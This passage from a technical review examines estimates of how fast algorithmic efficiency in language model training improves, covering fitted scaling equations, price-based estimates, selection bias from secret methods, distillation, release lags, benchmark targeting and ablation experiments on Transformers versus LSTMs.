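The researchers then modelled capability as k × log(compute) + b, where k is how much a model gains from extra compute with the same training recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. Estimating k required families of models that differed in size but not in recipe, and only three had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

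The estimate of other developers' progress therefore depends on twelve models from one company. The rate is 4x a year using the slope from Llama 2 and 20x using the slope from Llama 3.1. The researchers suspect that the Llama 3.1 slope is wrong but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1x to 50x.

The compute figures for the frontier models come from public data, including estimates for models whose developers disclosed little. The main analysis excludes the distilled models that outsiders can identify, but developers often don't reveal whether they used distillation. The researchers mention that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, one of its leading reasoning models, from GPT-4.5. Including the known distilled models gave an estimate of about 5x a year, so excluding them made little difference.

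### Using prices instead of training compute

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of unknown training compute by studying inference, the running of a finished model. It measures how quickly the price of reaching a given test score fell between April 2024 and late 2025. For each model, it multiplies the number of tokens used on a benchmark by the lowest market price per token, then fits the logarithm of this cost as a function of the model's score and the date.

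One estimate of algorithmic progress uses the prices of open-weight models. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should push its price close to the cost of running it. A closed model may become cheaper simply because its owner accepts a smaller profit.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price for open models fell by 4.6x a year. The researchers estimated that hardware costs fell by 30% a year, and removing that effect left an efficiency gain of 3.2x a year, with a 90% range of 1.5x to 6.8x. A competition mathematics test gave 3.3x. The samples were small, with 35 price observations for the science test and 30 for the mathematics test, and a model could appear more than once if its price changed.

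Both results exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. When the researchers included all open models, the rate fell to 1.9x on mathematics and 0.85x on science. A rate below 1 means that, after the hardware adjustment, a given score became more expensive. The researchers attribute the lower rates to many developers aiming for other things, such as speed or different abilities. That is plausible, but excluding the beaten models also favours models that happen to do unusually well on one test.

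### Why post-training hardly appears

Post-training is the work a developer does on a model after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Ho and Besiroglu's team deliberately left it out. Studies that use benchmarks include some of its benefits because they test finished models, but they mostly leave out the compute it uses. Developers publish so little about post-training compute that Epoch AI sees no reliable way to estimate a trend.

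Suppose a company uses 1e25 FLOP for pretraining and another 1e25 for reinforcement learning, and its model matches an older one that needed 4e25 in total. The true gain is 2x, but an outsider who knows only the pretraining figure will calculate 4x. Scher argued that this error hardly affected the catch-up estimate, because post-training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most of the models, though Grok 4 was an exception. That argument weakens as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

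Outsiders could also make the opposite error and miss a large unpublished advance. If the company finds a way to do the same reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute, the data outsiders use (the model's score, release date and pretraining compute) stays the same.

Some researchers exclude reasoning models from their estimates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which compares developers, leaves out ten of them because it lacks data on the compute they use while answering. This makes the comparison cleaner but omits the kind of model that frontier developers now concentrate on. One of the few attempts to measure the gain from reasoning, listed in Epoch AI's survey of estimates, found that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10x on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH. This was a single jump on tests that suit reasoning models, so it can't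 be converted into an annual rate.

### Best guesses in 2026

Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 study and the benchmark study, surveyed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. Unlike most of the published estimates, this guess is meant to cover post-training too. Ho based it on judgment rather than calculation and indicated that it could easily change.

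Ho also gave reasons to doubt a rate of 10x a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs don't look that different. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, along with methods whose gains grow with scale. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a lower rate of 2x to 5x a year.

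Eli Lifland makes a similar upward adjustment in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. Lifland puts most estimates of efficiency gains at fixed performance between 2.5x and 3.5x a year, but guesses that the overall gain is 6.3x. Compute has grown by about 4.5x a year, so this guess implies that software accounts for 55% of progress.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found much less movement on some tests. They used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score a developer could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. The limit kept rising only in mathematics. If methods had made compute 10x as effective every year, the limits should have risen on most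 tests, unless scores were already near the ceiling. This is reason to suspect that fast estimated rates partly reflect progress on particular skills.

Estimates from later in 2026 mostly reuse older ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on government control of advanced AI, gives a range of 3x to 60x a year, drawn from work by Scher and by Ho. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the group's research on the subject, had no newer estimate of the rate by November.

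The most recent estimate, from October, is that efficiency improves about 2.5x a year, with a 95% range of 1.5x to 7.5x. It comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which examines whether AI systems doing AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips. The answer depended more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli averaged four earlier estimates, giving half the weight to the price-based estimate and splitting the rest equally among the 2024 language-model study, an older study of image recognition, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

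The last of these pulls the average down. Tadepalli used only the gains that did not depend on scale, which came to 2.6x over eleven years, or about 9% a year. Without that input, the same weights would give about 3x a year.

### Why similar numbers confirm less than they seem to

| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Annual rate (range) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training to a given loss | 2.7x (1.8x–6.4x) | Calculated from known size and data |
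| Scher, 2025 | Training to a given index score | 16x or 57x; overall view 20x (2x–200x) | Partly disclosed, partly estimated |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training to a given capability | 6x (1x–50x) | Partly disclosed, partly estimated |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Running a model that reaches a given score | 3.2x (1.5x–6.8x) | Not used |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | A mixture of training and running | 2.5x (1.5x–7.5x) | As in the four source studies |

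Several of these figures are close to 3x, and Amodei's guess of 4x is only slightly higher. Tadepalli treats the match between the training and inference figures as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) thinks the match is a coincidence.

Byrnes attributes the fall in inference prices mainly to distillation, which can make a given score cheaper to reach even if nobody learns to train the largest models more efficiently. A rate of 3x a year for inference is therefore weak evidence that training at the frontier improves at the same rate.

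Byrnes also gives an example of how different quantities can produce similar numbers. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched its performance for $73. The cost had fallen about 600x, halving roughly every nine months, which is close to the 8.4 months in the 2024 study. But Byrnes guesses that 6x of this came from cheaper hardware and 2.5x from using the hardware better, leaving 5x from better learning methods and 8x from better data. If the guess is right, the number of operations needed fell by only 40x, or 1.7x a year.

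The estimates are also not fully independent. Scher and the 2025 benchmark study both used Epoch AI's compute figures, and the price study used Epoch's benchmark results. Scher and the price study both used data from Artificial Analysis. An error in one of these sources could bias several estimates in the same direction. The 2024 language-model study, one of the four that Tadepalli averaged, shares at least one author with each of the other three and took its basic method from the image-recognition study.

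Researchers also check whether a new method is sound by comparing its results with earlier work. Ho and colleagues said the rough match with the 2024 result made them more confident in their capability scale. This check is reasonable, but a method that passes it can't count as fully independent evidence for the earlier result.

The ranges are so wide that the estimates were unlikely to conflict. A true rate of either 3x or 6x a year would fit every range in the table. If two developers started level and one progressed at 6x a year and the other at 3x, the first would be eight times as efficient as the second after three years.

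## How missing and secret data bias those estimates

These estimates have wide ranges partly because there are too few models to study. More data would narrow the ranges but wouldn't remove selection bias, which can make even a very precise estimate wrong. This bias arises when the quality of methods that outsiders can't see is related to which models they can study, or to the compute behind those models.

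### Developers with unequal methods

In the equation from the 2024 language-model study, the quality of methods depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year, or xAI having better ones than universities. Whitfill added a term, e, for how far a developer's methods are above or below the average for their date:

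q_D = exp(g_D × (Y − Y0) + e)

As before, q_D is how efficiently a model learns from its data, g_D is the annual growth rate of that efficiency, and Y − Y0 is the number of years since the base year. Whitfill then simplified the problem by ignoring the limits from model size and the loss that no model can remove. Taking logarithms of what remains gives:

ln L = ln B − b × ln D − b × g_D × (Y − Y0) − b × e

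Outsiders know the loss L, the amount of data D and the date, but not e. If developers with better methods also tend to use more data, outsiders who fit the equation without e will attribute to data some of the improvement that came from the hidden methods. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias.

Let s be how much e rises, on average, when ln D rises by one among models of the same date, and let h be the annual growth of ln D. With enough models, Whitfill's result comes to:

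estimated b = b × (1 + s)

estimated g_D = (g_D − s × h) / (1 + s)

If s is positive, outsiders overestimate the value of data. They therefore subtract too much for dataset growth and divide by too large an exponent, both of which make progress look slower. Whitfill's theorem is that the bias in the estimated rate has the opposite sign to the covariance between log data and hidden quality. The theorem holds if datasets have grown, more data helps, methods have improved, and s is above −1. The same reasoning applies to model size and compute.

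An invented case with two developers, Ash and Birch, shows how large the error can be. Each doubling of effective compute adds one point to a model's score. Every year, both developers quadruple their training compute and triple the efficiency of their methods. Birch's methods are always twice as efficient as Ash's.

Suppose Birch also has more compute, 4e24 FLOP against Ash's 1e24. Birch has 8x Ash's effective compute and scores three points higher. An outsider who assumes both companies use equal methods sees a three-point gap from two doublings of compute, and concludes that each doubling is worth 1.5 points. A year later, both companies have quadrupled their compute and their scores have risen by 3.58 points. The outsider attributes three of those points to compute, which leaves 0.58 for better methods. At 1.5 points per doubling, the outsider estimates that methods improved 1.3x over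 the year, when they actually improved 3x.

Now suppose Birch needs less compute because its methods are better, and trains on 1e24 FLOP while Ash uses 4e24. Ash scores only one point higher with four times the compute, so each doubling appears to be worth half a point. The outsider therefore attributes one point of the next year's gain to compute and 2.58 points to methods. At half a point per doubling, those 2.58 points amount to a 36x gain from methods in a year.

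Whitfill also simulated models with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, varying their hidden quality at random. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year, about half the study's own estimate for data efficiency. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These are continuous growth rates, so 45% means about 1.6x a year and 93% about 2.5x. The study's coefficients also imply about 2.5x, so a true rate of 1.6x with moderate selection could have produced them. Whitfill warned against taking the magnitudes too seriously, since they depend on how much hidden quality varies.

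Experiments that change the amount of data but keep the method fixed give some evidence on the real correlation. In them, b is about 0.37, and selection can't affect that figure. The 2024 study put b at about 0.04. Because b is the denominator of the estimated rate, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the rate about nine times smaller. The correction applies to the growth rate, not the multiplier, so 2.5x a year would become about 1.1x.

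Whitfill called this a first-pass argument and described it as "weak evidence" in a short summary, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The two exponents could differ for many reasons, and the 2024 study attributed the gap to the scale of its models. The ninefold figure also corrects only b. If selection had caused the whole gap, s would be −0.89, and the time trend would need correcting too. In Whitfill's simplified model, the true rate of progress would then be negative if datasets had grown by more than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster. Methods surely didn't get worse between 2012 and 2023, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

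Anson Ho, the study's first author, nevertheless admitted in an article for Epoch AI that the assumption of equal methods is "clearly false" and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Do better methods go with more compute or less?

Whitfill gives reasons why better algorithms could go with either larger or smaller budgets. Companies with the largest datasets tend to employ the best engineers, so they may also have better methods. But a company that only wants to release the leading model, and can do so cheaply, has little reason to spend more. For example, Anthropic can beat xAI with a modest amount of data if its algorithms are sufficiently better.

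Both arguments could be right about different samples. A sample that includes university groups will contain many models with little compute and ordinary methods, which pushes the correlation up. In a sample of frontier developers, the correlation could easily be negative.

The 2025 benchmark study allows a rough check on newer models. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from Llama families with a fixed recipe, which gave an average slope of 0.168 and progress of 6x a year. When they instead fitted compute and date together across all developers, they got about 20x a year. Their figures imply a slope of about 0.12 in that fit. If the average Llama slope is right, the lower slope suggests that models with more compute used somewhat worse methods than others of the same date, and that 20x is too high. But the Llama 3.1 family alone also has a slope of 0.12, so the evidence is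 weak.

When the researchers instead fitted a single line through all the models and ignored their dates, the slope rose to 0.22 and the estimated rate fell to 2.7x a year. They expected this error because later models have both more compute and better methods. If dates are ignored, gains from better methods are wrongly attributed to compute.

Adding the date can cause the reverse error. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the compute of notable models has grown at a fairly steady 4.1x a year, so a time trend may count the growing benefit of an old scale-dependent method as new progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same criticism with an extreme example, in which better algorithms don't help until a developer has enough training compute to use them.

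Giving each developer its own term in the equation partly corrects this bias. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* does this for 809 models. The term removes any advantage that a developer holds constantly throughout the period, but not one that grows or shrinks, and not the differences between a developer's own models. After accounting for compute, date and developer, the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency still used its compute 41 times as efficiently as the model at the 10th. If a company uses its best recipe for its largest run, or for its smallest, the original bias returns. The terms for OpenAI and Anthropic are also so imprecise that neither differs significantly from zero.

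Whitfill suggests running experiments or finding something that changes a developer's compute without affecting its methods. A late delivery of chips might qualify, unless the shortage pushed the engineers to find more efficient methods.

### The developers that drop out

When developers hide their training compute, their models often drop out of the data. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. Costa chose the systems partly for the records available, so the proportions don't describe the whole field, but they fit a pattern in which compute figures are missing for the models most likely to use unpublished methods.

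Costa found only seven systems, all closed models, with both a compute estimate and a result on one well-known measure of capability, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A line fitted to seven points can't separate the effects of compute, algorithms, data and testing conditions.

The missing models bias the estimated rate if the gap between open and secret developers has changed over time. If secret developers have always been 4x more efficient than open ones, and both improve by 3x a year, the open models alone give the right rate. If the two started level and the secret developers pulled 4x ahead over four years, while the open ones improved by 3x a year, the secret developers' true rate was 4.2x a year.

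A developer that stops disclosing its compute partway through the period also biases the estimate. Suppose two developers both improve their efficiency by 3x a year, and the one that later stops disclosing is always 4x ahead. In the first year both disclose, so the geometric mean of the sample's efficiency is twice the other developer's. Four years later only that other developer is left in the sample. The mean has risen by about 40x instead of 81x, so an outsider will calculate 2.5x a year instead of 3x.

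A missing model can also make progress look too fast. With the fixed-score method, this happens when the missing model is an efficient early one. Leaving out an efficient recent model makes progress look too slow. The direction of the bias is clearer for the leader's position, because if the most efficient developer is missing, the best developer in the data will be some way behind it.

### Compute figures that are guesses

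Researchers can keep secretive developers in the sample by estimating how much compute their models used. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that probably took at least 1e25 FLOP to train, and inferred several of the compute figures from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then read off the compute that matched the score of the model with unknown compute. Its estimate was the median across benchmarks.

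Under this procedure, an unusually efficient model will appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI tested the procedure on models whose compute was known by hiding the true figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error in its published examples was for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0e24 FLOP but was estimated at 4.6e24. Anyone who relied on that estimate would have missed a 4.6x efficiency advantage. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was too low, at 2.6e25 FLOP instead of 3.8e25, so the model would have looked about 1.5x as efficient as it was.

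Epoch AI tried to limit the error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. It didn't use the procedure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high. It also left out reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering, and video models, which have no standardised benchmarks. Eight of the 33 models have no figure, and all eight are from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

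Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, warns researchers who study how benchmarks relate to compute to exclude compute estimates inferred from benchmarks. Including them would make the argument circular, because these estimates already assume that a secretive developer has typical methods. In a study of Chinese models, Epoch AI left 11 such estimates, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, out of its main dataset because they were more speculative.

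Estimates based on hardware or cost avoid the circularity but can be just as imprecise. Epoch AI estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute at between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP, a ninefold range, based on Anthropic's remark that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The database's three confidence grades allow errors of up to 3x, 10x and 31x in either direction, and these are only 90% ranges. Two published guesses for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about 60.

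The effect on the estimated rate depends on which models' compute estimates are wrong. If every estimate is 2x too high, the rate doesn't change. If only the newest model's estimate is too high, by the 4.6x seen for DeepSeek-V2, a true rate of 6x a year measured over two years will look like 2.8x. If only the oldest model's estimate is too high by that much, the rate will look like 13x. Even random errors don't cancel out in the fixed-score method, because it keeps only models with record-low compute. This usually excludes models whose compute is overestimated and keeps those whose compute is underestimated, which pulls the trend line down.

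*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* relies on outside guesses for 16 models. Dropping these models didn't change the paper's main conclusion, that compute explains most of the progress at the frontier, so it's less likely that a few bad guesses produced the result. But dropping them also removes the large closed models most likely to contain secret methods, so the check replaces bias from bad guesses with bias from missing data.

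### Models trained on other models' answers

Distillation distorts the estimates even when a developer reports its compute accurately, because researchers normally count only the final model's training. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT and kept 97% of its performance with 3% of its training compute. Someone starting from scratch would have to train BERT first, using 103% of BERT's compute in total, but counting only DistilBERT's training suggests an efficiency gain of about 33x.

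Open models can benefit from closed ones in the same way. Suppose a leading company trains a closed model on 1e25 FLOP, and another developer uses its answers to train an equally good open model on 1e24 FLOP. Using published methods without those answers, the second developer would have needed 2e25 FLOP. The leader's methods are therefore twice as efficient, but anyone who compares only the compute used to train the two models would conclude that the public methods are ten times as efficient. Estimates based on the compute of such open models overstate what public methods can do alone and understate the leader's advantage.

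When a leading company distils a released model from one of its own unreleased models, outsiders make the opposite error and credit the company's methods with performance that came from the unreleased model.

For the field as a whole, distillation makes progress look faster than it is while its use is spreading. If no developer uses it at first, and three years later every developer does and saves 10x, it multiplies each year's estimated progress by about 2.2, so a true 3x a year looks like 6.5x. Once everyone uses it, the extra growth stops unless distillation keeps improving.

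Researchers can exclude only the distilled models they know of, and synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, makes it harder to decide which models count as distilled. Ho and colleagues think many recent models used some synthetic data, but couldn't tell how much or decide how much should disqualify a model. However, Anson Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude both distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Distillation is therefore unlikely to explain all of that progress, unless the exclusions missed a great deal.

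Whether to exclude distilled models depends on what is being estimated. A follower that can copy a capability with a tenth of the compute saves the rest, so an estimate of catch-up progress should include that saving, but an estimate of how good the follower's own methods are should leave it out.

### Release dates lag behind methods

Outsiders date a method by the release of the first model that uses it. By then the developer has chosen the recipe and trained, post-trained and tested the model, while its researchers have kept improving their methods. If nine months pass between choosing the recipe and releasing the model, and methods become 3x as efficient each year, the company's newest methods are 2.3x as efficient as those in the model it has just released. At 10x a year, they are 5.6x as efficient.

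A constant delay doesn't affect the estimated rate, since it shifts every point on the graph equally. But if companies cut the delay from twelve months to six over three years, the models released in those three years contain three and a half years of progress. A true rate of 3x a year would then appear to be 3.6x.

Release dates are particularly misleading when the models come from different developers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues note that carelessly applying the fixed-score method to this pair would imply progress of 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year. OpenAI had developed its methods separately over a much longer period, so the comparison mostly measures how much the two companies differed.

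### Training for the test

Developers also choose training data that resembles popular benchmarks. If they do this more each year, scores rise faster than general ability, and outsiders attribute the difference to better methods.

Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing nine benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a score with ten on which none had. All were created since 2024. Models seemed more capable on the first group by 0.12 units on the study's scale, or between two and three months of progress at the frontier. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

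The effect is still not negligible as an efficiency gain, because at the study's average slope, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling training compute. If the whole effect had appeared in a single year, correcting for it would reduce that year's estimated progress from about 6x to about 3x. If it had been there all along, the rate would need no correction. The test may also miss some targeting, because a developer that trains its models heavily on competition mathematics will also raise their scores on mathematics benchmarks it never mentions.

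Some of the difference between models' scores may come from practice with a type of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) argues that models with only pretraining may do badly on reasoning tests because they have seen few such tasks, not because they can't reason. It proposes giving every model a short round of reinforcement learning on the test's questions, without the correct answers, before comparing scores.

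Specialisation seems to matter most in mathematics. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports that the 41x spread between a developer's models grew to 186x when a mathematics benchmark replaced a general one, and suggests that some developers may have targeted mathematics. If followers target benchmarks more than the leader does, they will look closer to it than they are. Anson Ho thinks targeting justifies lowering estimates of progress only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

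### Which way the errors add up

In this table, the leader is the developer with the most efficient methods, and its lead is how far those methods are ahead of public ones.

| Source of error | Estimated rate for the field | Estimated lead of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal methods within a year | Too low if better methods go with more compute, too high if they go with less | Treated as zero unless the equation has developer terms |
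| Missing models | Too low if secretive developers improve faster or stop disclosing; can be too high if efficient early models are missing | Too low if the leader is missing |
| Compute guessed from scores | Too low if new models are overestimated, too high if old ones are | Too low if the leader's compute is overestimated, too high if it is underestimated |
| Distillation | Too high while its use is spreading | Too low if others copy the leader, too high if the leader copies its own hidden model |
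| Delay before release | Unchanged if the delay is constant, too high if it is shrinking | Too low for the methods the leader uses today |
| Benchmark targeting | Too high if it is increasing | Too low if followers do more of it, too high if the leader does |

Nobody knows whether these biases, on balance, make estimates of the field's rate of progress too high or too low. Unequal methods could cause the largest error, and its direction depends on a correlation that outsiders can't observe. Distillation and benchmark targeting probably make progress look too fast, but even good measurements of them wouldn't settle the question.

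The common claim that public data understate hidden progress is most secure when applied to the gap between what a company can do now and its latest release. A company can always go back to its old recipe, so its private methods are at least as good as the ones it has released, and usually better. The claim is also plausible for an efficient developer whose compute outsiders have inferred from its scores.

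Hidden methods can be ahead of public ones without improving faster. If a company makes steady progress and stays nine months ahead of its own releases, its lead over them is a constant factor, and outsiders see its true rate of improvement. Outsiders can also either underestimate or overestimate the leader's advantage over public methods. Suppose a company's latest released model appears to need a third of the compute of the best public one. If the company has since made its methods 2.3x more efficient, its present lead is 6.9x. But if a hidden larger model also accounted for 4x of the released model's apparent efficiency, the lead is only 1.7x.

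## Experiments that rebuild public methods and what they leave unexplained

A controlled experiment avoids selection bias because the researcher decides which model gets which method. She trains one model with a method and another without it, keeps the rest the same, and measures how much extra compute the second model needs to perform as well. But she can only test methods she knows about, and a research budget usually limits her to small models.

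Gundlach and colleagues used experiments like this to look for the source of an estimated gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. That figure comes from compounding the rate of progress that the 2024 language-model study estimated from released models.

### Taking a modern Transformer apart

The researchers started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which takes only about 1.6e15 FLOP to train. They replaced its modern components with older ones, retuned the learning rate each time, and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss.

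| Modern component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a formula applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Rotary encoding, which tells the model the order of the words | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87x |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | Older schedules | Under 1.05x |
| AdamW, a procedure for adjusting the parameters | SGD | 1.67x |

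Even these small gains don't multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer with four older components at once. Based on the separate results, it should have needed 3.55x as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33x. Old parts seem to work better with one another than in a modern model. Patel and Han found a similar shortfall in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Multiplying their separate gains of 12.0x from data and 3.7x from model recipes gives 44x, but they measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year for six years, or about 15x.

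The largest change in the period was the move to the Transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. At this tiny scale, all the tested innovations together, including that move, gave a 7.9x gain. Gundlach and colleagues took further gains from other people's papers: about 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to 76x, and 22,000x is still 290 times larger.

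### Two changes that matter more in large runs

Their proposed explanation is that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. In the first version of their results, as Epoch AI reports them, the modern Transformer was 6.3x as efficient as the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26x as efficient at 3e16 FLOP.

The revised version assumes that loss can't fall below a floor of 1.9. The LSTM's loss above that floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.067, where C is training compute, and the modern Transformer's in proportion to C^−0.093. A Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with compute C. The Transformer's compute multiplier grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling each time the LSTM's budget rises tenfold.

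The second scale-dependent change is in how a developer divides compute between a larger model and more text. Under the rule that Kaplan and others published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4x as large on 1.9x as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that a model 2.8x as large, trained on 3.5x as much text, would be better. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this change from Chinchilla's equation rather than testing it.

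Gundlach and colleagues put the 2023 frontier at 1.3e22 FLOP. At that scale, the move from the LSTM to an early Transformer gives 352x, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x and everything else 2.6x. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Together, all the changes give about 3,360x, which leaves a gap of only 6.5x to 22,000x. The version presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, had accounted for 6,930x, which left a gap of about 3x.

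The extrapolation is the weakest step. The experiments stopped below 1e18 FLOP, and below 1e17 for LSTMs, so the estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM's curve by about five orders of magnitude. An estimate for the 2025 frontier, near 1e23 FLOP, extends it further. Even the 26x figure depends on some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need nearly 8e17 FLOP to match a Transformer trained on 3e16.

Small errors in the curves can change the total greatly over such distances. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the 0.026 difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the losses at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. They also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might have improved the LSTM results. Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds scale dependence plausible but objects that the dependence may itself vary with scale.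 The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017, so somebody with a modest budget could extend them a long way.

### Could secret methods fill the gap?

Unpublished methods mostly don't account for the gap between the 22,000x estimate and the gains the experiments reproduced. The estimate came largely from models whose developers had published papers about them, and its data ended in 2023, when the present secrecy was just beginning. A method that OpenAI has used secretly since then can't have raised a number calculated from other developers' earlier models. The gap is also smaller than the error in the extrapolation, so there may be nothing left to explain.

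Some of the missing progress probably comes from public methods that the experiments left out. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach checked the results against the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The contest's records imply a gain of 6.77x between 2019 and 2023, while the experiments predict 2.85x. Gundlach thinks some of the difference comes from tricks that work only in the contest, but that the experiments probably also missed some innovations.

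A published paper can leave out something valuable. In a discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reader compared Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, with two open model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, with about a tenth of the compute. The reader saw no algorithm in the Gopher paper that obviously explained the difference. Byrnes, who wrote the essay, suspected the training data, since DeepMind's contained about 20 times as much text from books. If so, Gopher had an advantage that outsiders couldn't copy, even though its design was published.

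The experiments rebuild public methods, and the part they fail to explain is also public progress. They therefore provide little evidence of how large today's unpublished advances are.

### What scale dependence means for secrecy

Only groups that can afford large training runs can confirm a method that helps only at that scale. Suppose a method's multiplier is 1x at 1e20 FLOP and grows by a factor of 1.3 for every tenfold increase in compute. A university group that trains at 1e21 FLOP will measure 1.3x, which it could easily mistake for the effect of a lucky choice of learning rate. A company that trains at 1e25 FLOP will get 3.7x. The company could even publish the idea without losing much of its advantage over the university, as long as it kept the results of its large runs private.

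The Chinchilla correction is a real example of an advance whose benefit depends on scale. According to Forethought, the old and new scaling rules perform about equally well at 1e20 FLOP, but the new one gives a gain of about 10x or more at the frontier. A company that had noticed the error in 2021 and kept quiet would have had an important secret, but anyone who tested both rules at 1e20 FLOP would have seen no reason to switch.

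Some methods lose their advantage as models grow. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives an example in which this depends on one setting. When a parameter called κ is 0.75, the advantage of its optimiser, ADANA, over AdamW shrinks as models grow. With κ at 0.85, the advantage grows instead and reaches a compute saving of about 40%. A company that had learned this privately would have needed to keep only the value of κ secret.

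Researchers can also underestimate a published method for years. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture of experts with a constant 2x gain, but Forethought cites two later studies with higher estimates. One put the gain at 7x at 1e22 FLOP and the other at 20x at 1e20 FLOP, and both found that it grows with compute. Such a large disagreement suggests that outsiders can't pin down the value of even this well-known method.

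Scale dependence also means that developers can get different efficiency gains from the same published methods. Forethought compares two totals from the original extrapolation, 21,400x for developers whose runs grew with the frontier and 155x for a developer that stayed at 1e18 FLOP. Someone comparing these gains could wrongly conclude that the larger developer knew unpublished methods that the smaller one didn't.

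Companies with similar budgets, however, may struggle to keep scale-dependent advances secret from one another. Forethought argues that larger runs make such advances easier to find, because a big enough gain shows up even when the implementation is poor. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, a poor first attempt would still beat an LSTM trained with the same compute by a wide margin. Scale dependence is therefore a better reason to expect a gap between frontier companies and everyone else than a lasting gap among frontier companies.

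### How much compute the published innovations took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied how much compute it takes to develop an advance. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used by all the models trained for the original paper.

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations to develop. These were mostly ways of doing the same calculation faster or spreading it over more chips, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to show that the results stayed the same. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Barnett estimates that researchers limited to the total compute that went into GPT-2 could have developed about half of the 36, and that researchers limited to eight H100 chips could also have developed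 about half.

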